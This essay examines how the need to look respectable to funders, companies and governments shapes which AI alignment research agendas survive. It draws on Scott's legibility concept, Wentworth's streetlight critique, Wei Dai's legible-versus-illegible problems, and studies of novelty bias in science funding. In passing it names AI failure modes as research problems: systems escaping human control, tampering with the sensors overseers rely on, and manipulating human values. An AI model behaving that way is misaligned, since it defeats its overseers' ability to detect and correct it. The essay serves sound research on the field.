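# How the Need to Look Respectable Has Shaped Which AI Alignment Research Agendas Survive

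## What legibility means and what is being claimed

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, gives that definition and divides the work into training systems to behave as intended and gathering evidence about whether they do. Much of the worry is about more capable future systems that might pursue aims nobody gave them and escape human control. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which examines 94 alignment papers using ideas from anthropology and philosophy, describes the idea that alignment research can prevent this as a "contested belief".

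Alignment research can't get its final test until the AI systems that matter most exist, but people at charitable foundations, universities, AI companies and government departments have to decide now which research to pay for. Many of them have no background in the work they are judging. Critics inside the field have complained for years that depending on these people favours research whose progress outsiders can see over research whose progress they can't, regardless of which matters more. This visibility to outsiders is usually called legibility.

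### Scott's forests and roads

The term "legibility" comes from the study of government. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility "a central problem in statecraft". Premodern rulers knew very little about their subjects' wealth, land or even names, which made it hard to tax or conscript them. So officials imposed permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers, which replaced varied local customs with systems an outsider could read.

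Scott gives an everyday example in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several nearby towns also have their own Durham Road. These names work for locals but would confuse an ambulance dispatcher, and on state maps the road is Route 77.

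Scott also describes simplifications that, unlike renaming a road, changed the thing they were supposed to measure. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and by Scott's account their health suffered for more than a century. From about 1765, foresters in Prussia and Saxony learned to treat a forest as a quantity of saleable timber. They planted new forests to make that quantity easier to calculate, with trees of one species and age in straight rows. Yields were good for nearly a century, until the trees exhausted the soil that the old forest had built up and growth fell steeply.

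Research funding partly resembles the state simplification Scott describes. If grantmakers count papers or working demonstrations, researchers have a reason to produce them, and perhaps to drop questions that yield neither. But Scott also credits simplification with making public health measures and poor relief possible, and blames the great disasters on its combination with utopian planning, an authoritarian state and a population too weak to resist. A foundation can't force anyone to take a grant. Donald Boudreaux, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound's *Promiscuous, Productive Ideas* (2010), pointed out that standard forms let far more people coordinate. That matters a good deal in science, where strangers can check and build on a result stated in familiar terms.

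In discussions of AI, people use "legible" in two senses. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), by Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would be unlikely to deploy an AI while it remained unsolved. The complaint about funding is mainly about research, where legibility means how easily an outsider can see what the work is about and whether it is making progress. A problem can be legible even when the research on it isn't. For example, government ministers can understand the danger of an AI that deceives its makers, but very few could judge a mathematical theory meant to rule out such deception.

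### Evaluability, association cost and fit

Legibility pressure is pressure on researchers to choose, reshape or abandon work so that outsiders will accept it. It works through three channels, each of which calls for different evidence.

Evaluability is whether a funder or reviewer can judge the quality of the work from what it produces. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reported that the research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was "especially difficult to evaluate". It thought few people had the right background to assess it. Part of the difficulty is that a mathematician can confirm that a proof is correct, and even that it was hard to find, without knowing whether the theorem would help make an AI safe.

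Association cost is the damage to reputation that a backer expects from being linked to a person or an idea. It can cause work to lose support even when everyone agrees the work is competent. MIRI faced this problem when choosing its name. Until 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, after the "singularity", a hypothetical moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. The immediate reason for the change was confusion with Singularity University, which had just bought the institute's annual conference. But MIRI (2013) told its supporters that, in its market research on new names, researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The institute deliberately chose a bland name. A user of the forum LessWrong, in *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, was glad to be rid of a word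 that gave newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations".

Fit is how well the work matches the audience's existing concepts, methods or commercial aims. The alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates it in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with a thinly disguised story about the head of an AI company who needs a safety strategy and consults two thinkers. One thinks alignment is so hard that nobody should be racing to build advanced AI. The other's view, read generously, sometimes permits racing, and the company adopts it. The story is invented, so it shows only what the mechanism would look like. Real cases are usually more ambiguous. Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI's staff had very little hands-on experience with machine learning, because its intuition was that safety research works best alongside cutting-edge machine learning. That intuition could be a preference for the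 familiar or a sound view about how to make progress.

The channels can also conflict. A clear experiment showing that a company's main product is dangerous would be very easy to evaluate but would fit badly with what the company wants to hear.

### What survives, and what counts as surviving

Research agendas compete for support. An agenda is a set of problems that people pursue together, with a stated reason why solving them would help align AI.

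A conceptual agenda advances mainly by theory, definitions and proofs. The best-known example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers, which was MIRI's main programme for years. One of its problems is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to verify. An empirical agenda advances mainly by experiments on existing machine-learning systems. Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a trained neural network, is mostly empirical.

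Empirical work and prosaic alignment overlap heavily but are not the same, although people often equate them. Prosaic alignment means aligning AI built with known machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. For example, the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit founded in 2021, works on aligning present kinds of AI systems, but much of its work is mathematical.

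Outsider projects are work of either type with no university, company or established institute behind it. One example is Orthogonal, which started in 2023. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count of people and organisations in the field, lists it under agent foundations with a staff of one. An outsider project may suffer from association cost or poor evaluability even when its topic is fashionable, because no institution vouches for it.

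An agenda survives if it still has people working on it, money to pay them and new results. Whether a particular organisation survives is a poor guide to this, because work on an agenda can continue elsewhere. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists MIRI's technical research, with ten people, as having closed in 2024. The same table lists three smaller groups still active in agent foundations, with about eight people between them. The compiler estimated these rough figures from staff pages, LinkedIn and published output. If they are roughly right, agent foundations had survived as of 2025, but as a very small part of a technical field of about 600 people. This definition of survival is easy to meet, and much of the complaint about legibility is about the relative size of agendas.

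### The field from 2000 to 2026

- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute. In its early years it mostly writes for the public and tries to interest intellectuals in the risks of AI. From 2006 it runs a conference, the Singularity Summit.
- 2013: The institute becomes MIRI. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) announces a move from "movement-building" to technical research. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki page, credits Luke Muehlhauser, its director from 2011 to 2015, with making it more professional and improving its standing with donors.
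- 2014: The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book-length analysis of the dangers of AI more capable than people, with Oxford University Press.
- 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, picks 37 research teams from almost 300 proposals to share about $7 million over three years. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, names the donors as Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. In December a group including Musk and Sam Altman launches OpenAI.
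- 2016: Open Philanthropy's head, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, says the foundation will make AI risk a major priority that year. MIRI adds a machine-learning agenda to its theoretical one.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic, an AI company with a large alignment programme of its own.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November. About 400 people work on AI safety, by the estimate in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, 300 of them on technical research.
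- 2023: Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced AI.
- 2024: MIRI turns to policy and public communication. Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had directed since 2005.
- 2026: The field is now an official concern as well as a research community. Over 100 experts contribute to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and their colleagues, and 29 nations nominate members of its advisory panel. The most recent headcount, from 2025, is about 1,100, almost half of it in non-technical work such as policy.

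The outsiders whom researchers had to persuade changed over this period. In 2005 they were a few sympathetic donors. By 2016 they included a large foundation and the heads of AI companies, and after 2023 they included civil servants. The technology was changing too. ChatGPT brought alignment to the attention of governments, and it also marked the arrival of systems on which a student could run a useful experiment in an afternoon. A rise in empirical work after 2022 could therefore be explained by either the new audience or the new technology.

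### The claim and its rivals

The claim is that if two agendas would do equally much to make AI safe for the same effort, the one that outsiders can judge more easily, find less embarrassing and find closer to their existing views is more likely to keep its people, its money and its flow of results. This is a claim about tendencies, so the survival of a few odd-looking agendas doesn't refute it.

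A stronger version of the claim is that the pressure has pulled most of the field away from the work that matters most. Wentworth holds something close to this. He compares alignment researchers to the drunk who dropped his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. The streetlight effect is working where progress is easy, which isn't quite the same as legibility pressure, because a researcher with a private income and no audience could still drift towards easy problems. Choosing an easy problem is evidence for the claim only when the choice depends on what outsiders will accept.

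Four other explanations could account for the same history, and each could be partly true alongside it.

The simplest explanation is that the agendas that lost ground may have been worse. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues this about mathematical approaches. It says that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often through "dumb hacks", and expects the same of alignment. If that's right, a perfectly informed funder would have made much the same choices. But it is hard to know what such a funder would think, because many of the verdicts on merit come from reviewers whose ability to judge is what's in dispute.

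An agenda can also aim at the right problem but give researchers nowhere to start. Funders openly take this into account. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists three criteria for choosing causes: importance, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how far extra effort can be expected to help. A LessWrong reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". Of the four rival explanations, tractability is probably the hardest to tell apart from evaluability, because under both, agendas with visible results keep their funding. Telling them apart would require cases where insiders agree that an agenda is making progress but outsiders can't see it.

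An agenda may have declined because the technology changed. It might have been a sensible bet in 2013, when nobody knew what advanced AI would be built from, and a poor one once large language models had arrived. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) argues that certain earlier concerns don't apply to language models. If this explanation is right, agendas should decline after technical breakthroughs, including those their funders understood easily, and a change of funder alone should make little difference.

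Lastly, the researchers may have given up on the work themselves. If they abandon an agenda while they still have money to continue, it is hard to blame their funders directly. Their stated reasons are then some of the best evidence available, but they need careful interpretation. Someone who has failed for ten years to interest anyone outside a small circle may well conclude that the problem is hopeless, and may not be able to say how much of that conclusion came from the mathematics and how much from the lack of interest.

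## Arguments for how selection by visible progress would work

A field can fill up with easy problems, even if no funder prefers them, when researchers with something to show stay and the rest leave. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) relies mainly on this idea. It treats the choices of AI companies as a special case and adds a psychological explanation of why individuals avoid hard problems.

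### Alice and Bob

Wentworth imagines two new researchers with computer science degrees from a mid-ranking university, each on a short grant or a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when its overseers can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge find the truth. After a few months Alice understands much better why her problem is hard, but she correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob has some small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

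Wentworth thinks Bob's results do nothing for any likely bottleneck in alignment, but the model doesn't depend on that. It assumes only that anyone can see Bob is making progress on something, while his effect on humanity's survival is very hard to estimate. Visible progress therefore determines who stays in the field. Wentworth says the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The model predicts a field full of easy problems either way, so finding such a field wouldn't show whether researchers chose the wrong problems.

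In Wentworth's telling, Alice might change subject, burn out, or lose her grant when her funders notice that she has no output. Only the lost grant is clearly legibility pressure, and even then her funders are right that she has made no progress. Their mistake, if they made one, was to stop paying someone who is stuck on an important problem.

Wentworth also gives a reason to doubt that the filter removes work on hard problems just because they are hard. He reports that some people, most notably physicists, do get traction on them, and that he met many at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He says selection wasn't removing these people because many of them were making progress. If he's right, the filter removes work on hard problems only when it isn't making visible progress, which is roughly what a sensible funder would want. The remaining worry is about work whose progress outsiders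 can't see, or work that would start to progress with a few more years of funding.

### The company that chooses a convenient theory

In the special case, a company head adopts whichever safety theory permits racing, and visible output doesn't affect the choice. Wentworth leaves open whether the company head wants political cover or is sincerely worried but bad at noticing his own rationalisations. Selection then happens again inside the company, where the version of the theory that spreads among the staff supports racing more strongly than the original.

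Here, ideas are selected for how well they fit what a company already wants to do, which should leave different evidence from the process that removes Alice. Someone could compare a thinker's published views with the strategy of a company that claims to follow them. Honest misunderstanding would produce errors in both directions, whereas selection for convenience would produce errors that mostly favour what the company already wanted to do. This is probably the least disputed part of the essay. A LessWrong reviewer who scored the essay as unhelpful overall still accepted that AI companies have real incentives to think alignment is easy.

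### Flinching away

Selection takes time, but Wentworth thinks newcomers drift towards easy problems almost at once. His third character, Carol, starts on the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on. In extreme cases, nobody could tell that anything had gone wrong. Researchers could then no longer try something, watch it fail and fix it, and they would have no reliable signal for training the AI to behave better. Carol briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, but she sees no way to begin and turns back to something easier.

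In Wentworth's account, a researcher chooses an easier problem first and justifies the choice afterwards. She may introduce a simplifying assumption and say the original problem is impossible without it. She may call her work useful progress, or hope that it will help align near-term AIs, which can then solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she never asks whether solving the easier problem would help solve the original one, because her social circle treats the work as useful.

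Any of those reasons could be a good one, though. Wentworth says that someone who is flinching will always find another rationalisation when argued out of the last. This makes the model very hard to refute, because a researcher with a sound reason for choosing an easier problem looks just like Carol. He admits that he is speculating about what other people are thinking. Carol also has no funder, and her only audience is her friends, who are insiders, so flinching is better understood as a separate cause of the streetlight effect than as a form of legibility pressure.

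Wentworth's remedy fits this psychological account better than it fits a complaint about funders. He blames student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, for filling the field with fairly ordinary science undergraduates, and he would recruit people with about the skill of a physics postdoc instead. Recruiting them would do little good if funders couldn't recognise strong work. But he also wants the recruits to form a community mostly separate from the present field, so that their peers reward progress on hard problems, and this part of the plan is about who judges the work. The reviewer who disliked the essay says it gets checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

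### How quickly a filter works

Some invented numbers show how strong the selection effect could be. Suppose fifty researchers work on an easy problem and fifty on a hard one. Each year, 80% of those on the easy problem and 20% of those on the hard one produce visible output, and one year's results don't affect the next year's. Funders renew grants only for researchers who produce visible output.

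Suppose 50 people start on an easy problem and 50 on a hard one, and each year funders renew only those with visible progress, on average 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. After one year, 40 people remain on the easy problem and 10 on the hard one. After two years, 32 and 2 remain. After three, the averages are about 26 and 0.4, so the hard problem has probably lost everyone. The fourfold difference in yearly output has compounded to a ratio of 4³ = 64, even though nobody in the example dislikes the hard problem and the funders treat every applicant alike.

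Now suppose the funders review everyone once, after three years, and ask for at least one output. A researcher on the hard problem has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of producing nothing in that time, so about 49% of them pass, compared with almost everyone on the easy problem.

| Review rule | Left on easy problem | Left on hard problem | Researcher-years paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year, output required each time | 26 | 0.4 | 184 |
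| Once after three years, one output required | 50 | 24 | 300 |

The ratio falls from 64 to about 2, although the problems and the people are the same. It falls because one good year can make up for two empty ones. A three-year review that required an output for each year would leave the same survivors as annual reviews. Experiments on science funding provide some evidence of how much such rules matter in practice.

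The lenient rule costs more, though, because it funds 116 more researcher-years. Of these, 88 go to the hard problem, mostly to people who have nothing to show at the time. A funder with a fixed budget would have to take that money from something else.

The assumption that years are independent could also be wrong in two ways. Hard problems may need two years of preparation before any results appear, in which case annual review would remove people just before they succeed. Or a researcher who produces nothing in the first year may be very unlikely ever to produce anything, in which case waiting mainly delays removing them.

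### When the filter is right

The same arithmetic can also favor good research. Suppose fifty researchers have sound approaches and fifty have hopeless ones, with the same 80% and 20% chances of visible output. Annual review then leaves 64 sound researchers for every hopeless one, and few people would object. Whether the filter is right depends on whether output is good evidence of value or mostly reflects how easy the problem was.

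Real output is probably evidence of both. Suppose that ten of the fifty people on the hard problem have promising approaches and a 50% chance of visible output each year, while the other forty are stuck and have a 12.5% chance. The average is still 20%. Three annual reviews leave about one promising researcher and almost none of the stuck ones, so nearly everyone who remains is promising, but seven-eighths of the promising researchers have been cut. The single lenient review keeps about nine of the ten promising researchers, along with about thirteen who are stuck.

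Which result is better depends on how valuable a success would be. If one breakthrough would justify decades of failed attempts, it is worth paying thirteen stuck people to keep eight more promising ones. If a breakthrough would be merely helpful and the money has good uses elsewhere, the strict rule may be better, even though it is hard on the people it removes.

A funder could also avoid comparing easy problems with hard ones by reserving a share of its budget for each problem and judging people only against others working on the same one. The survivors would then stay evenly divided between the problems. But someone would still have to decide which problems matter enough to deserve a share. Counting outputs doesn't help with that decision, and it is the judgement that funders without the relevant background find hardest to make.

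### Whether easy work is a mistake

Whether streetlighting is just sensible attention to tractability depends on how the parts of the alignment problem combine. If AI poses many separate risks, removing any one of them makes the world somewhat safer, so it makes sense to work where effort achieves most. *Focus on the Hardest Part First* describes the opposite case, in which an agenda needs solutions to A, B and C and will fail if any one is missing. Suppose C has one chance in ten of being soluble. A researcher who begins with A will waste that effort nine times in ten, however steady the progress felt. Starting with A still makes sense if it helps with C or gives an early sign of whether C is soluble.

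Wentworth writes about bottlenecks to survival, so he evidently sees alignment as this kind of all-or-nothing problem. He refers readers to his own earlier posts for the detailed case, and to *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022) by Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly carry over to many new domains but its training to behave well doesn't. He reviews a series of research proposals and judges that most either avoid this difficulty or assume it away. For example, he supports more interpretability research, but thinks its practitioners have aimed at targets too modest to let anyone understand and redirect an AI after such a turn.

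Soares and Wentworth agree that the field avoids the hard part of alignment, but they disagree to some extent about where it is. Wentworth gives eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a hard problem, while Soares accuses a plan built around it of assuming the problem away. Soares does think Wentworth's own programme, on whether different minds arrive at the same concepts, attacks the central difficulty, though he notes that Wentworth was by then mostly working on something else. Soares also warns that he has probably misunderstood some of the proposals, and he includes an imagined sceptic who finds him far too confident that the "sharp left turn" will come. A grantmaker who accepted the whole complaint about streetlighting would still not know what to fund.

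Another reply is that most work in any field is weak, a point the hostile reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* credits to Leo Gao, a commenter on the essay. Bad incentives produce a lot of poor research everywhere, and a few people do good work anyway, so it is unfair to expect alignment to be an exception. This is a fair answer to a complaint about the average paper, but a weaker one to Wentworth's complaint, which is about which strategies spread. A field can survive many bad papers if its best work attracts students and money, but it's in trouble if weak work attracts them because it is easy. Deciding which of these describes alignment means looking at the most successful agendas one by one.

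Having to convince other people can also catch mistakes. A theorist who works for years without a test can become attached to an elegant idea that doesn't describe anything real, and an outsider's demand for a working example may be the idea's first serious test. Leopold Aschenbrenner raises doubts of this kind about mathematical approaches in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, including those of Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment team and whose later research looks for mathematical ways of reasoning about neural networks. Aschenbrenner praises Christiano's earlier conceptual work and is very excited about his organisation's separate work on evaluating AI models, but doubts that the mathematics will succeed. That is a judgement about method, which may be wrong, but the reputational harm of association can't explain it.

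A grantmaker learns something from watching a demonstration fail. A successful demonstration shows that the method works on the case demonstrated, but the grantmaker may have no idea whether that case resembles the dangerous one. Having to convince outsiders is therefore more likely to expose an idea that doesn't work than one that works but doesn't matter, and Wentworth's complaint is about the second kind.

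### When solving a visible problem might do harm

Wentworth thinks most easy work is useless. Wei Dai argued in November 2025, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, that some of it may be worse than useless. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow its deployment, while they can see unsolved safety problems.
2. Some serious problems are obscure to them, or fall into a common blind spot, and won't hold deployment back.
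3. Solving a visible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time for solving the hidden problems.

Dai concludes that, for someone concerned with existential risk, working on highly visible problems has low or negative expected value, much like making AI more capable. Working on hidden problems doesn't have this drawback, and making one visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution before deploying AI. But even if leaders wait until five visible problems are solved, solving one of them early brings deployment forward only if it would otherwise have been solved last.

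Dai's original post gives no examples of hidden problems, and several readers complained. A follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists many, including that power granted by AI may corrupt the people who hold it and that AIs may manipulate human values, deliberately or not. It also lists the possibility that much of human morality is a product of competition for status, in which case an AI that faithfully acted on it could produce frightening results.

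Dai connects this to research funding in a single sentence, which suggests that problems hidden from leaders are also more likely to be hidden from researchers and funders, and so neglected. This is plausible, but Dai offers no evidence for it, and a specialist grantmaker may see many problems that a government minister can't. One commenter pointed out that many researchers working on present-day AI could accept Dai's reasoning without changing what they work on, because they think the problems they study are already hidden from executives and policymakers and will become obvious only around the time the solutions are needed.

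The most common objection in the thread is to the first premise, because leaders often deploy AI despite problems that everyone can see. A commenter recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot, Grok. Dai replied by replacing "legible" problems with problems that are likely to delay deployment. This keeps the argument valid, but it then covers much less research. Dai's own examples of problems that do delay deployment are fairly crude, such as a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons or says it wants to exterminate humanity, while much alignment research is about subtler failings. Another commenter doubted that Anthropic would ever postpone a model because the document describing its intended behaviour was mediocre. If that is right, improving the document makes the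 model better without speeding up its release.

A different objection is that visible problems may be visible because they matter. One commenter described a possible world in which visibility and importance go together, and in which Dai's advice would send scarce researchers away from urgent problems towards "fruitless navel-gazing". Dai compares visible and hidden problems on the assumption that they are equally tractable, but a commenter gave a good reason to doubt that they usually are. As AI systems get closer to being dangerous, researchers can demonstrate a problem in an experiment, which makes it easier both to see and to work on. Work on the problem might therefore be most valuable when it is most visible, although the commenter conceded that other people will also be working on it by then.

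Solving visible problems can also be a prerequisite for solving hidden ones. Dai attributes this defence to Christiano, who used it to justify work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In Dai's restatement, aligning current models is an easily understood problem, and solving it builds the knowledge and skills needed for the more obscure problem of aligning much more capable ones. Dai questions how strong that dependence is, and asks whether working on even less visible problems would be safer and more valuable. The defence is strongest when the easy part teaches researchers something about the hard part, an exception consistent with *Focus on the Hardest Part First*. A commenter on Dai's post thought RLHF had done the reverse, and that people often make progress on visible problems in ways that make the hidden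 ones worse. Both sides can cite the later history of RLHF, which went from safety research into commercial chatbots.

In the follow-up, Dai sounds close to giving up on explaining every hidden problem to the people who need to understand it. The post ends with an alternative from a discussion with a reader, Will Petillo. Decision-makers could learn that important problems they can't see probably exist, and that deciding on deployment by looking only at the visible ones is therefore very risky. This is almost the opposite of Wentworth's plan for a separate community, which would shield hard problems from what Wentworth considers the wrong audience, the same one Dai wants to take them into account. If Dai is right, some pressure on researchers to explain themselves to outsiders is useful, provided they respond by explaining the obscure problem instead of switching to an easier one.

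### Telling the explanations apart

Legibility pressure and the four rival explanations can each make visible work a larger share of the field, so that trend alone isn't enough to choose between them. Their predictions differ for cases where only the audience or only the work changes.

- If the surviving agendas were simply better, specialists and generalists should mostly rank the same proposals in the same order, and hiding the applicants' names and institutions should make little difference. Ideas from the losing agendas should rarely reappear later in successful work. Legibility pressure predicts a gap between expert and lay judgements, and predicts that a respectable name will raise a proposal's chances.
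- If tractability explains the pattern, researchers with secure incomes and nobody to impress should abandon hard problems about as often as researchers on annual grants. Under legibility pressure some agendas should fail despite progress that insiders can see, and the rules of review should matter a great deal, as they do in the worked example.
- A change in technology should hurt agendas selectively, whoever funds them. A very abstract agenda that still applies to language models would survive, while an experimental one tied to an older kind of AI would not. Legibility pressure should hurt abstract agendas together, and the timing should follow the arrival of new funders.
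- Researchers who gave up of their own accord should leave while money is still on offer, and should be able to point to particular results that disappointed them. Their next projects should be no easier for outsiders to judge than the old ones. This is the weakest of the tests, because people who expect a rejection may leave before it comes.

Relabelling would be better evidence for legibility pressure than any of these. If researchers keep the same problems and methods, describe them in terms a new audience likes, and then receive more support, none of the four rival explanations accounts for the increase. In practice, a new description usually changes the work a little too, so testing this requires closely comparing what the researchers did before and after.

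## Experiments on how science funders treat unfamiliar work

The best evidence on whether funders mark down work they don't understand comes from outside alignment, mainly from medical research and machine-learning conferences. A medical school, for instance, can send one proposal to a dozen randomly chosen reviewers and see whether the specialists score it differently from the others.

### Specialists gave the lower marks

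*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which insiders judged research proposals more harshly than outsiders did. This is roughly the opposite of the simplest complaint about legibility, that outsiders judge work harshly because they can't see what is good about it. The experiment was a real competition at an American medical school for research ideas on endocrine-related disease, and it drew 150 short proposals. Twelve winners each got $2,500 and a better chance at a later round worth $1 million. The 142 reviewers were accomplished medical researchers, about a third of whom had published on the disease. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them.

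Reviewers who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher on average. The researchers also used the medical literature's standard subject keywords to measure how far each reviewer's publications were from each proposal. The most distant reviewers scored a proposal about one point higher than the closest did. This difference is large, since scores had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points after adjusting for differences in proposal quality and reviewer generosity. Proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so the difference can't be explained by specialists receiving worse proposals.

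Boudreau and colleagues think specialists give lower scores because they notice more flaws. Rivalry could also explain the lower scores, but scores fell steadily as evaluators got closer to the proposal's field instead of dropping sharply for the nearest competitors, and the effect was no stronger for especially novel proposals. An alignment theorist who would rather be reviewed by fellow theorists might therefore get a lower score from them than from a generalist. A whole agenda could be at a disadvantage if a funder sends its proposals to close specialists and a rival agenda's to generalists, then compares the scores.

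The specialists also put the proposals in a different order, which can change who gets the money in a way that lowering every score equally would not. Ranked by its closest reviewer alone, a proposal moved an average of about 32 places from its position in the ranking by all its reviewers. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places. Some of the movement must be noise, since one person's score is much less reliable than an average of fourteen. But when the researchers tried to remove the quirks of individual specialists, the specialists' ranking of the better proposals differed more from the group's, which suggests that the specialists were seeing real differences.

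If that's right, it is some indirect evidence for the gap between expert and lay judgement that we would expect from legibility pressure. But the "lay" judges were also medical researchers, so none of them was as far from the work as a philanthropist reading a paper on mathematical logic.

Reviewers who know the applicants' names and discuss proposals together may behave differently. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their result with Li's 2015 study of committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Li found that proposals citing committee members were more likely to win grants, and that the committees' decisions on them matched a citation-based measure of quality more closely. Familiarity may therefore help applicants both because reviewers favour people close to them and because reviewers can better tell which of those people have good ideas.

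### The penalty for novelty

Reviewers in the same competition also gave lower scores to very novel proposals, a result that is more widely quoted than the first. The researchers measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They estimated that going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by about 2.7 points. Nearly all of the drop occurred in the most novel fifth, and among fairly conventional proposals a little more novelty raised the score. An earlier version, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), estimated that each standard deviation of novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. Doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of this effect.

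This is weaker evidence than the result about specialists, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. The researchers had to compare different proposals and adjust for factors such as topic, length and the author's publication record. They had the necessary information for only 689 of their 2,130 scores. Without any adjustments, the penalty for novelty was a quarter of a point, which is small enough to be due to chance, so the novel proposals in this competition didn't score much worse than the others. The researchers find it reassuring that adding more controls generally made the penalty larger. They also accept that the reviewers may have been right to penalize very novel ideas, because such ideas may really be worse on average.

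### Novel papers take longer to succeed

Tracking novel work after publication is one way to check whether reviewers are right about novelty. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) followed 661,643 papers from 2001, across all fields, for 15 years. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant areas of research. By this test, 89% of the papers had no novelty. They called the top 1% in each field highly novel.

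Highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the most-cited 1% of their field, which raises a 1% chance to about 1.6%. They were also somewhat more likely to be among the least-cited 10%. The timing may matter more to a funder than the size of the advantage. In the first couple of years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited, and they pulled ahead only from the fourth year. They also appeared in less prestigious journals, with impact factors (a measure of how often a journal's papers are cited) about 17% lower than for comparable papers. A funder who judged researchers by citations or journals after two years would have tended to reject the people whose papers later did best.

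Scientists in other fields gave the novel papers most of their recognition, which is surprising given the complaint about legibility. For their first seven years, these papers were less likely than others to be highly cited in their own field, and they never gained a clear advantage there. Their long-run success came from other fields, where their odds of being highly cited were 95% higher. But the scientists in those fields had found a use for the work, so they were in a different position from a grantmaker deciding whether to pay for it.

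The study's definition of novelty is slightly biased toward successful work, because Wang and colleagues counted a new pairing only if another paper reused it within three years. They used this rule to exclude trivial combinations, and they also tested alternatives to it. They looked only at published papers, so the study provides no direct evidence about novel projects that never got money.

Researchers disagree about how to measure novelty, and the choice can change the result. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues searched 17.9 million papers for unusual pairings rather than entirely new ones. The papers with the highest impact were overwhelmingly conventional, with a few unusual pairings. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Azoulay and others that measured novelty by unusual keyword pairs, much as the medical school experiment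 did, and found that papers with more of them received fewer citations. If that is the right measure, reviewers who marked down novel proposals may have been making a reasonable forecast.

More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) reports little overlap between its own approach and an existing one, because the two rest on different ideas of novelty. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) compares computed scores with labels other scientists had given the papers, such as "Interesting Hypothesis". Scores based on a single kind of distance between concepts matched only a few of the labels as expected, but scores that combined several kinds did better. According to *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025), a common and easy way to check a new measure is to see whether it predicts citations. But if researchers keep only the measures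 that predict citations, they will naturally find that novel papers get cited.

### Long grants and early failure

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi applied to the NIH for money for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and it worked within four years. When he applied for renewal, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work that resulted. His story is poor evidence, though, because we rarely hear from scientists who ignored similar advice and failed.

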